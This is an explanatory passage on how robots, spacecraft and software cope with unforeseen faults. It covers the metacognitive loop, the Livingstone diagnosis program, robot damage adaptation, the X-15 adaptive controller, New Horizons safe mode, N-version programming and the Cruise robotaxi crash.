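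Now suppose the engineers write failure-specific algorithms for the most common problems. Only five unexpected cases remain each month, and the monitor detects four. Each detection saves £40, so the monitor saves £160, but its false alarms still cost £250. Supporters of replacement expect to reach this situation. But the monitor may still be worthwhile if the remaining failures are more serious than the ones the engineers fixed. In this example, each detection would have to save more than £62.50.

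Two of the grid versions, steady and decaying exploration, fail this test. They scored below standard Q-learning over the full 10,000 steps, so their responses did more harm than good in that time.

### What designers still have to foresee

Designers supply all of the loop's expectations, types of failure and responses, so one could object that this general mechanism is only a longer list of anticipated faults. Haidarian and colleagues acknowledge that the loop may seem only to push "the problem into another form", but reply that a few general strategies apply to almost any anomaly.

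The reply is convincing for detection, since a machine can check an expectation such as "I should be moving forward" without a list of obstacles. But Anderson and colleagues admit that the loop may miss a new opportunity in a place the machine has learned to avoid, because the machine's performance doesn't fall.

The reply is weaker for repair. When the user repeated the order for the Boston train, trying again would have sent the same wrong train. The program had to reconsider which train the user meant, a response suited to dialogue. The Bayesian network also needs probabilities linking indications, failures and responses, and nobody has data on a fault that has never occurred. Poor estimates may only cause the module to try responses in an inefficient order. But if none of the listed responses suits the fault, the module can only stop, give up or call for help.

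### Livingstone's models of spacecraft parts

Other general methods require designers to anticipate much more. Schmill and colleagues cite related work by Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak, who built the diagnosis program Livingstone at NASA's Ames Research Center. It flew on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999 as part of the Remote Agent, an experiment in letting software control a spacecraft.

Livingstone used one general algorithm for every part of the spacecraft, but engineers first had to write a model of each component. Each model listed the component's possible modes, including failures such as "stuck closed", along with its behavior in each mode and the probability of each failure. The program compared these models with the commands sent and the sensor readings, and searched for the most probable combination of modes that explained the readings. It then looked for the most economical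 set of commands that would restore the required function.

For example, suppose the software commands a valve to open but the flow sensor reads zero. If valves stick closed one time in 1,000 and flow sensors fail and read zero one time in 500, a failed sensor is the more probable explanation. But suppose a pressure sensor beyond the valve, with the same failure rate, also reads zero. A stuck valve would explain both readings, whereas the alternative requires both sensors to have failed. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of that is one in 250,000, so a stuck valve is now 250 times more probable. The program can then open a backup valve.

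This approach, called model-based diagnosis, makes combinations of faults much easier to handle. For the earlier robot with 100 components, engineers would write 100 models instead of responses to 44,550 pairs of faults, and the program could diagnose a pair that nobody had considered. The models also allow more precise repairs than the loop's general responses.

On Deep Space 1, the Remote Agent handled several simulated hardware faults. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a faulty sensor and switched to a control mode that didn't need a stuck thruster. But during the first run, a timing bug in the Remote Agent's own code kept it from turning off the ion engine on schedule. Livingstone's models described the spacecraft's hardware, not this code, so it could not diagnose the bug. Ground controllers detected the problem without a model of its cause because they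 expected the engine to stop and saw that it had not. They halted the experiment, then completed its objectives in a second run a few days later.

### Vision and language models as monitors

Expectations are harder to write for a robot arm than for a spacecraft engine, because many of the arm's possible failures can be detected only with a camera. Researchers now train vision models to recognise normal operation, or use language models to interpret the scene. These monitors were still uncommon in late 2025. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of systems that turn images and instructions directly into movements, found that most could not detect or respond to failures.

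Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested a method very similar to the metacognitive loop. They trained a vision model on 3,700 camera images from normal operation of a robot arm. During a task, the software compared each new image with the stored ones and reported an anomaly if even the closest match was too different. It then tried three generic repairs in order of cost, moving to the next only if the anomaly persisted:

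1. Pause for four or five seconds.
2. Move the arm slightly, by about two centimetres.
3. Restart from a position that had led to success before.

In the first experiment, the arm had to reach a door handle while the researchers interfered, for example by blocking its view with a hand. It failed in all 20 trials without monitoring, but succeeded in 15 with monitoring and repair. Pausing led to three of these successes, moving slightly led to three, and restarting led to nine. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the monitor missed an anomaly and the arm hit the handle.

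The second experiment used a different arm and a general-purpose control program to put an object in a bowl. In 25 trials with interference, the success rate was 60 percent with monitoring and 48 percent without it, a difference of three successes that could easily be due to chance. The researchers removed each obstruction after five to eight seconds, which made waiting more useful than it would be against a permanent change.

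The vision model was trained only on normal images, so it didn't need a list of possible obstructions. The researchers did use images of known anomalies to set the detection threshold, although they note that normal images alone would have been enough. They didn't compare the generic repairs with responses written for each kind of interference.

False alarms were common, particularly when the arm's own movement blurred the image. In a separate test on 467 images, 96 of them anomalous, the reported accuracy implies 79 correct detections and 28 false alarms. By Anderson and colleagues' cost test, monitoring would be worthwhile if the benefit of a detection were at least about a third of the harm from a false alarm. If only one in 100 images were anomalous, rather than the one in five in this test, the same error rates would produce about nine false alarms for every correct detection, and the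 benefit of each detection would have to be about nine times the harm from a false alarm.

A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it compares. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that checked whether a robot's actions were consistent from moment to moment. In one task, it detected only 12 percent of the failures in which the robot consistently did the wrong thing, such as misplacing a cover. The researchers therefore added a model that interprets images and text to judge whether the robot was making progress. Many monitors that use such models again require failures to be collected first. *Fail-RAG* (2026) reports that a large share of recent methods adapt an existing model using recorded examples of robots failing.

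Newer robot software also addresses when to give up on a repair, a question Schmill and colleagues left open. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that pauses after an anomaly, takes new readings, attempts a correction and checks whether it has restored the required physical condition. If not, the system uses the failed attempt to plan another. It stops after 60 seconds, or earlier if it can't verify a required condition. The design also accounts for the fact that restarting by returning the arm to an earlier position doesn't put a dropped object back.

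A language model can also help anticipate dangers. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that dangerous situations vary endlessly in their details but most belong to a limited number of abstract types, which is close to the loop's central hypothesis. Its system, FORTRESS, uses a list of about ten types, such as "near human" or "high temperature". A text model measures how close in meaning a description of the scene is to each type, compared with descriptions of safe scenes. For example, a ladder alone may be safe, while a person on a ladder is close to "worker injury".

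The tests used scene descriptions for boats and cars, and data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of dangerous scenes detected and the share of safe scenes accepted.

| Method | Boat | Car | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI's text model | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
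| FORTRESS with OpenAI's text model | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Asking o3-mini directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

FORTRESS scored best in each setting, but with a different text model each time. Engineers who chose Voyage AI's model because of its result on boats would have done worse on the robot than if they had directly asked either reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini. Much stronger reasoning models have since replaced both, so direct questioning would probably do better today.

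The advantage of FORTRESS is that it responds quickly, because it does the slow work during normal flight and stores the results. On a drone, asking a language model for possible failure modes took about 4 to 16 seconds, and finding possible landing sites took about 6. In an emergency, the system needs about a hundredth of a second to assess danger and 1.3 seconds to plan a route.

For the boat and car tests, the researchers wrote the ten types of danger themselves. For the robot, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a picture of the room and asked it for a list. In a further test with drone scenes, language models proposed up to 50 types. Accuracy generally improved as the lists grew, then levelled off, and with the best text models, the generated lists worked better than the researchers' own. A language model can therefore help foresee danger, but the researchers still wrote the possible responses,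 such as landing on an empty flat roof. FORTRESS only chooses where and how to carry them out.

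## Adapting to damage without diagnosing it

The metacognitive loop and FORTRESS both choose among responses that designers wrote in advance. A robot with many joints can move in far more ways than anyone could write down, and some of those movements may still work after a part breaks. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes a method called Intelligent Trial and Error, which lets a damaged robot find one of these movements without working out what is wrong.

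### A map of gaits for an intact robot

Their main test robot was a hexapod, a walking machine with six legs and 18 motors. Its gait depends on 36 numbers that set how far each joint swings, when, and for how long. Trying combinations on the damaged robot would take far too long, so a computer does most of the searching beforehand, in a simulation of the intact robot:

1. It classes gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, to the nearest quarter. Five possible values for each of six legs give 5⁶, or 15,625, types.
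2. It simulates 400 random gaits and stores each under its type, along with its speed.
3. It picks a stored gait at random, changes a few of the 36 numbers and simulates the result.
4. It stores the new gait if that type is still empty, or if the new gait is faster than the one already there.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has simulated 40 million gaits.

The map holds about 13,000 gaits, each the fastest found of its type. Making the map took two weeks on a 16-core computer, but engineers need only one for each robot design. The simulation includes no damage, but the map still helps a damaged robot because its gaits use the legs in very different ways. Whichever leg breaks, some gaits hardly depend on it.

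The robot starts experimenting when its performance drops by an amount that its users have chosen. It treats the speeds in the map as guesses and corrects them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from measurements of similar cases and also gives the uncertainty of each estimate. If *P*(*x*) is the simulated speed of gait *x*, the corrected prediction is:

*μ*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) + **k**ᵀ **K**⁻¹ (**m** − **p**)

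**m** lists the speeds measured so far and **p** the simulated speeds of the same gaits, so **m** − **p** gives the simulation's errors. The vector **k** gives the similarity of *x* to each gait already tried, from 1 for identical gaits to almost 0 for very different ones. The matrix **K** gives the similarity of the tried gaits to one another, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Using its inverse avoids counting the same evidence twice when two of those gaits are alike.

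After one trial, and ignoring noise, the formula reduces to the simulated speed of *x* plus the error times *x*'s similarity to the tried gait. If a gait is slower than predicted, the predictions for similar gaits therefore fall, while those for very different gaits barely change. With the hexapod's settings, one trial noticeably changed the predictions for about 10 percent of the map.

The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of *μ*(*x*) + 0.05*σ*(*x*), where *σ*(*x*) is the uncertainty of the prediction. It stops when:

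fastest measured speed ≥ 0.9 × highest *μ*(*x*) in the map

### Three trials with invented numbers

Suppose a robot has lost a leg and its map holds only five gaits. Gaits A and B have a similarity of 0.8, C and D have 0.5, and all other pairs are unrelated. The speeds below are illustrative and in metres per second. Asterisks mark measured values.

| | Simulated | After trial 1 | After trial 2 | After trial 3 |
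|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait A | 0.40 | 0.10* | 0.10* | 0.10* |
| Gait B | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gait C | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.20* | 0.20* |
| Gait D | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gait E | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.28* |
| Speed needed to stop | | 0.324 | 0.270 | 0.252 |

The robot tries A because it was fastest in simulation, but A reaches only 0.10, which is 0.30 below its prediction. This lowers the prediction for B by 0.8 × 0.30, or 0.24. C now has the highest prediction, so the robot tries it next. C reaches 0.20 instead of 0.36, which lowers the prediction for D by 0.08 and leaves E with the highest. The robot walks at 0.28 with E, which is fast enough to end the search, so it keeps E. Adding the small bonus for uncertainty would not change any of these choices.

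The robot never tried B, because the poor result for A had already ruled it out, and it never learned which leg was missing. The speed a gait had to reach for the search to stop also fell as the predictions fell. When the search stops, the robot has found nearly the best gait it expects the map to contain, but that gait may still be poor.

### Results for the hexapod and a robot arm

Cully and colleagues ran the search 40 times on the real hexapod in each of six conditions. They compared the results with those of a standard gait that moves the legs in two alternating groups of three.

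| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Median after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of leg damage, the median recovery took eight trials and 66 seconds. Most runs took less than the two minutes highlighted in the paper, but the slowest 5% took 134 seconds or more. Only two of the 240 runs reached the 20-trial limit without meeting the stopping rule.

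The team also tested an eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. They tested 14 kinds of damage, such as a joint stuck at 45 degrees, with 15 runs for each. For 12 of the 14, the arm got within five centimetres of the bin's centre in all 15 runs, usually in about ten trials or fewer. For the other two, it succeeded in 60 and 80 percent of runs, because the movements it needed were not in the map.

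To find out which part of the method mattered, the researchers removed or replaced parts and tested each version on simulated hexapods with one leg missing. Bayesian optimisation is the search procedure described above, and policy gradient is an older method that improves one gait in small steps.

| Method | Speed after 17 trials (m/s) | Speed after 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Trial and Error | 0.26 | 0.31 |
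| Random choice from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian optimisation in the map, ignoring simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient in the map | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Bayesian optimisation of all 36 numbers | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Policy gradient on all 36 numbers | 0.02 | 0.06 |

After 17 trials, picking gaits from the map at random worked about five times as well as the best search without a map. So most of the benefit came from the two weeks of preparation, and choosing the trials carefully added a smaller but useful amount. The comparison did not include a gait designed for a known missing leg, so it doesn't show how much speed the robot loses by adapting without a diagnosis.

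### Learning without going back to the start

Many trial-and-error methods assume that someone returns the robot to its starting position after each attempt. Nobody can do that for a robot in a collapsed building, and a robot facing a wall shouldn't test its fastest forward gait. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a method in which the robot learns from the movements it makes on the way to its destination.

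The map sorts about 1,500 actions by where each takes the intact robot in three seconds. After damage, Gaussian processes correct the predicted distance and turn. A planner then samples many sequences of actions from the robot's current position and favours those that reach the target without hitting an obstacle even if the predictions are somewhat wrong. The robot carries out only the first action, measures where it ended up, updates its predictions and plans again from there.

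In simulation, hexapods with three kinds of damage recovered 52 to 80 percent of the intact robot's performance, measured by the number of actions needed to reach each target. Planning with the uncorrected map recovered 38 to 68 percent. Half of these tests were on rough ground, although the map came from simulations on flat ground. A real hexapod missing its right middle leg needed a median of 13 actions per target in one arena and 18 in another, compared with 28 and 25 without learning. Each of these tests had only five runs.

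The experiment simplified the robot's task in other ways. External cameras tracked its position, it had a map of the obstacles, and it could take up to a minute to choose a three-second action. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues also think better actions very likely exist outside the stored set. They suggest updating the simulation with data from the damaged robot, perhaps once a day, and generating a new set.

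### Designing a gait for the legs that remain

*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (Farghdani and Chhabra, 2025) describes a method that needs no trials on the robot but does need a diagnosis, a list of the legs that still work. The software chooses an order for lifting those legs that always keeps at least three on the ground, then simulates the damaged robot with many step lengths, step heights and foot positions. Each round of the search builds new candidates from the best of the previous round, favouring gaits that move the robot far and straight with little rocking.

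The process takes less than an hour. In ten-second tests, a real hexapod with one leg missing travelled only 27 centimetres forward and turned 64 degrees before adapting. With the new gait, it travelled 67 centimetres and turned 13 degrees. With two other legs missing, the robot fell over before adapting and walked 28 centimetres afterwards.

The method requires at least two working legs on each side, so it covers six single-leg losses and nine two-leg losses. One procedure therefore replaces 15 hand-written gaits, although the experiments covered only four of these cases. The method treats a partly damaged leg as completely lost and assumes the robot can hold that leg out of the way. A hexapod running Intelligent Trial and Error could keep using a shortened leg and would usually be walking again within two minutes. The newer method makes more sense where a fall could end the mission but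 the robot can safely wait an hour.

### Policies trained on many bodies

Researchers have since moved much of the adaptation into training. *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) contrasts the earlier search through stored behaviours with recent methods that include faults when training a four-legged robot's policy, the neural network that turns sensor readings into joint movements.

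*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy receives no description of the body it controls. It adjusts its movements using a memory of commands and their results, which covers up to about 18 seconds and can include earlier falls. The network itself doesn't change.

The team then damaged real robots in ways that were absent from training:

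- They locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot. It tipped forwards, shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after two or three seconds. The training set contained no three-legged robots.
- They attached stilts, which made the legs far longer relative to the body than in training. The robot took a few unsteady steps and then walked.
- They cut off all four lower legs. The robot stepped on the spot at first, then began to walk with large swings of its thighs. The main text says this took seven or eight seconds, while a figure caption says tens of seconds.

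In another test, a two-legged robot with no ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. Liu and colleagues describe these recoveries as demonstrations and don't report how often each one worked.

*PolyMorph* (Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that controls robots with two, three or four legs and reads a file describing the robot's body. The team sent real robots along a 50-metre outdoor route with slopes and steps. Robots walking on four legs completed it in all 20 attempts, and so did robots in three-legged configurations that the policy had trained on. In a three-legged configuration absent from training, the robot completed the route in seven of ten attempts. It failed when it didn't lift a foot high enough and the foot caught on a branch or a raised edge.

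Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate of the success rate, which could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The policy also depends on an accurate body file, so after a breakage in the field, something would have to identify the damage and edit the file. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) partly addresses this problem. Its policy also uses a description of the body, but a separate model predicts the body's parameters. This is still a diagnosis, but it is expressed in measurements such as torque limits rather than as a list of named faults.

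### Is random training just a longer list?

A sceptic could say that these policies still depend on a list of faults chosen by engineers, except that the list is now built into a simulator. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026), for example, deals with joints that lose power. The real robot kept walking when its left rear knee lost power, but its designers had prepared for that kind of fault. Liu and colleagues accept that they designed their robot generator by hand and that designing one for other tasks might be hard.

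A policy trained on simulated faults can interpolate between them. Suppose the simulator weakens each of 12 motors by a random amount. Even with only ten levels of weakness per motor, there are 10¹² combinations, and training can include only a tiny share of them. But if the policy copes with a motor at 60 percent of its strength and at 70 percent, it will probably cope at 65 percent, even though nobody listed that case. The designers specify a range of faults, and the policy may handle everything inside it. This is an advantage over separate algorithms when faults combine, because there are far too many combinations to handle one at a time.

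Interpolation works best when similar faults require similar movements, which isn't always the case. In the power-loss experiments, a robot with a failed hip joint could still use that leg for support, but a failed knee often made it switch to walking on three legs. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle.

In simulation, PolyMorph's policy followed speed commands with a typical error of 0.19 metres per second on a robot missing its left hind leg, a body included in training. The error rose to 0.48 when the robot was missing its right hind leg instead, a body not included in training. Two rival policies failed this second test outright, so some of what PolyMorph learned carried over, but much less than one might expect for a mirror image. Oh and colleagues conclude that their policy is reliable only within the range of bodies covered by training.

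LocoFormer's results are more encouraging. In simulation, it controlled ten commercial and research robots it had never trained on, and did almost as well as specialist policies trained on each one. It averaged 0.96 out of 1, or 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for the specialists. At least two of the ten robots had hip or joint arrangements that the generator could not produce. A rival policy that received an exact description of each body, but had a much shorter memory, scored only 0.78. However, training LocoFormer took 500 times as much computing as training a specialist policy.

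Together with the locked knee and the missing lower legs, these scores are good evidence that broad training can cover some faults nobody listed in advance, though not that it covers every kind. LocoFormer's real-world tests all changed a robot's legs, wheels or load. They didn't include false readings from the balance sensor, which would corrupt the record the policy uses to adapt.

Intelligent Trial and Error is less open to the criticism that it lists faults, because its map contains movements and its simulator never simulates damage. But people still choose how to sort the movements. The researchers sorted the arm's movements only by where the gripper ended up, and they attribute most of the trouble with the two hardest kinds of damage to this simple choice. A richer map might have included the missing movements, but only those the simulator could produce.

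### The cost of a trial

A robot that learns by trial and error may damage itself. If each trial carried a 5 percent risk of a disabling fall, the risk over eight trials would be about one in three. Cully and colleagues ran their large comparison of methods in simulation because the same tests on the real hexapod would have taken months and repeatedly worn out or broken it. Some machines, such as a quadrotor that loses a propeller during take-off, have no time for trials.

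The robot also has to measure success. The hexapod estimated its speed with a depth camera, and when it flipped over, the software could wrongly report that it had moved several metres forwards or backwards. A large false reading would have caused the robot to rate flipping over as an excellent gait. The researchers therefore added a failure-specific rule, which the general method needed to work safely, that counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero.

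Even an accurate measurement may leave out something that matters. The hexapod's only goal was to go forwards as fast as possible. A delivery robot with the same goal might settle on a fast, lurching gait that tips out the parcel.

### The loss of the third X-15

The loss of an X-15 research aeroplane shows that an adaptive mechanism can make a problem worse. The three rocket-powered X-15s made nearly 200 flights for NASA and the US Air Force, and only the third had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96. That aircraft broke up in flight on November 15, 1967, and its pilot, Michael Adams, died.

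Control surfaces have a strong effect in thick air and very little near the edge of space, so the controller's gain, meaning how strongly it moves the surfaces to correct a given error, has to change throughout a flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain how the MH-96, the controller on one of the three X-15s, did this without a table of speeds and altitudes. It monitored its own output for oscillations at around half a cycle per second, a sign that the aircraft was becoming unstable. It lowered the gain if they grew beyond a set size and raised it otherwise, which kept the gain as high as stability allowed. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the other two, especially during re-entry.

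The accident began with an electrical disturbance at about 85,000 feet, which NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces to an experiment on board. The aircraft's heading drifted as it climbed to 266,000 feet, and on the way down it turned at right angles to its path and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams got out of the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was now diving upside down. The MH-96 controller then went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented any further recovery. The controller could not reduce the pitch angle, and the aircraft kept diving until it broke up at about 65,000 feet.

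According to NASA, the electrical fault set off the accident and the controller contributed to it. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, who reviewed the accident for NASA, also set out to analyse the interactions between people and automatic systems that contributed to the loss. One accident cannot show that adaptive control was more dangerous than fixed control. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the third X-15 was also the only one with advanced pilot displays, so it differed from the other two in more than its controller.

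Still, the MH-96 could respond to trouble only by changing its gain. Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, assuming that the disturbance had made one control surface 80 percent less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted, dived and spun much as the real one had, and its controller also went into a limit cycle. No available gain was adequate for an aircraft that had changed so much. The simulation did not reproduce some events, including the pilot's escape from the spin.

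The team then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same simulated fault and completed the flight. They concluded that with such a controller, all of the X-15's flights would have ended safely. One assumed fault can't support so broad a claim, and the new controller works partly because engineers had studied how its predecessor failed. Its equations include a term for lost control effectiveness and the exact limits of each surface's travel, so it can adapt to many faults of the kind that the simulation introduced. NASA later selected an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15's controller.

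## Stopping, restarting and calling for help

Many machines respond to faults in ways even simpler than the X-15 controller's changes of gain, without diagnosing the fault or learning from it. A space probe shuts down nonessential systems, a server restarts, several computers vote on an answer, or a driverless car stops and asks a person what to do. These responses can work against unforeseen causes because they depend on assumptions about the machine's situation rather than about the fault.

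| Response | Why the cause may not matter | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | An inactive machine does little further harm | A safe state exists and the machine can reach it |
| Restart | The program begins again from a known state | Restarting clears the fault |
| Vote among copies | Sound copies outvote a faulty one | The copies fail independently |
| Call for help | A person can work out what happened | A helper is available in time |

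### New Horizons, ten days from Pluto

On July 4, 2015, NASA's New Horizons probe was ten days from Pluto. Controllers were writing the commands for the flyby into the main computer's permanent memory while the same computer compressed data that it had already collected. According to Lakdawalla (2015), in *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event*, who took notes at a NASA briefing, the two jobs together overloaded the processor. Sky & Telescope (2015) quotes NASA's account of what the spacecraft did next:

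1. The onboard autopilot detected a problem and switched from the main computer to the backup.
2. It put the spacecraft into safe mode, which stopped the science observations.
3. It commanded the backup computer to re-establish contact with Earth.
4. The spacecraft began sending data to help engineers diagnose the problem.

Controllers lost the signal at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m. They knew the backup computer would need about an hour to start transmitting, so they looked for its signal and found it when they expected to.

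None of these steps refers to data compression or to writing memory. The probe had entered safe mode before, but never because of this fault, and it had stayed on its main computer each time. NASA later traced the overload to a "hard-to-detect timing flaw" in the command sequence and found nothing wrong with the spacecraft's hardware or software.

The mission lost 30 of the 496 observations planned from July 4 to the end of the close approach, or about 6 percent, and none of the 30 was essential to its main goals. Part of this loss was deliberate, because Alan Stern, who led the mission, suspended science until July 7 so that the team could concentrate on preparing for the flyby. As a failure-specific remedy, the engineers also decided not to write to that memory again during the encounter.

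Safe mode worked because its assumptions held. The probe could drift through empty space for three days without harm, and engineers on Earth had time to find the cause.

### When stopping would lose the mission

The same response would have been disastrous on July 14, because New Horizons couldn't slow down or turn back and had only one chance to observe Pluto from close up. SpaceNews reported that a message and its reply took nine hours and that NASA expected a return to normal operations to take one to several days, so the spacecraft would have been far past Pluto by the time it recovered.

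The flyby commands therefore ran in a separate "encounter mode", in which the computer would respond to such a fault by restarting and rejoining the timetable instead of putting the spacecraft into safe mode. Because this recovery would take about seven minutes, engineers scheduled every observation needed for the top-priority results more than once and kept the critical observations seven minutes apart, so that a single restart should not ruin both attempts.

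Stopping is even riskier during orbit insertion, when a probe must fire its engine at the right time, and for long enough, for the planet's gravity to capture it. If safe mode shut the engine down halfway through, the probe could fly past the planet and never return. Engineers therefore normally suspend safe mode during the burn and have the spacecraft switch to backup equipment if something fails and keep firing. An imperfect burn may still leave the probe in a usable orbit.

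Safe mode requires no knowledge of the fault, but its designers need to know when stopping is dangerous. They can list those periods years in advance for a spacecraft, whereas a car on a public road may enter one at any moment.

### What a restart clears

A restart discards a program's working state and starts again from one that its designers have tested. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, it removes the error but leaves the fault. That is enough when the problem came from a rare coincidence, such as the two jobs on New Horizons, or from a slow buildup, such as memory that a program never releases. If the cause is still there after the restart, the program can fail again. For example, a delivery robot that crashes whenever it reads a corrupted map will restart, read the map and crash again. Designers therefore usually limit the number of attempts and then try something else.

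Restarting quickly can make up for crashing often. A program that crashes once every 100 hours and takes 36 seconds to restart is unavailable for only 0.01 percent of the time. Cutting the restart to 18 seconds would halve that figure, and so would preventing half the crashes, but engineers could shorten the restart without knowing why the program crashes. Even 18 seconds is too long for some machines, though. A quadrotor hovering at two metres would hit the ground about 0.6 seconds after its motors stopped.

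### Twenty-seven programs for one job

A machine that can't pause for a restart can run several copies of its software at once. Identical copies protect against a broken processor but not against a mistake in the program, because every copy contains it. N-version programming, mentioned earlier, tries to solve this by running separately written versions and taking a majority vote on their outputs. If the versions fail independently, two out of three will rarely be wrong on the same input, and nobody has to know what the mistakes are.

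*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The tests were different for each program so that the screening wouldn't filter out shared mistakes.

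The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a failure if any of 241 output values was wrong. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ and the programs fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same input is:

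*P*(two or more) = 1 − Π(1 − *p*ᵢ) − Σ *p*ᵢ Π(1 − *p*ⱼ), where *j* ≠ *i*

The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs failed independently, two or more would fail on about 127 of the million inputs. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs, including two on which eight programs failed.

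Some pairs of programs failed in ways that were far from independent. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million, but program 20 failed on all 323 inputs that program 8 failed on.

Knight and Leveson blamed the difficulty of the problem, not communication between students or flaws in the specification. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the 45 mistakes found involved two or more programs.

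The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and nearly all the programmers were students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications and that it didn't prove N-version programming useless. The result did show that engineers can't calculate the reliability of a voting system by assuming that its versions fail independently. Engineers can't easily verify that assumption by testing either. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment could justify it at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

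In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

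They also measured how much voting helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three voting by majority failed 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. Voting removed about two-thirds of the failures, which is a real improvement, and a coding agent can now write the extra versions with little effort. But the figures imply that if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures, a reduction of more than 99.9 percent.

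Comparing programs can also show when a machine should stop. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. A disagreement between two programs doesn't show which one is wrong, but red signals are safe either way as long as trains stop at them. The system would not react if both programs produced the same wrong output.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

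Driverless cars have no equivalent of a red signal that stops everything around them. Their usual fallback is a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. A crash on October 2, 2023 involving the driverless taxi company Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, illustrates this.

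A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence from two outside investigations that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software classifies the collision as a side impact |
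| 1.78 | The car stops, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers the wheel slip and slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

It had dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

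Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software would pull the car out of traffic in many cases and keep it where it was in others, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how serious it seemed. Pulling over assumes that the car can move without hurting anyone. Both responses are general, but choosing correctly between them requires a diagnosis, and the software's diagnosis was wrong in this case.

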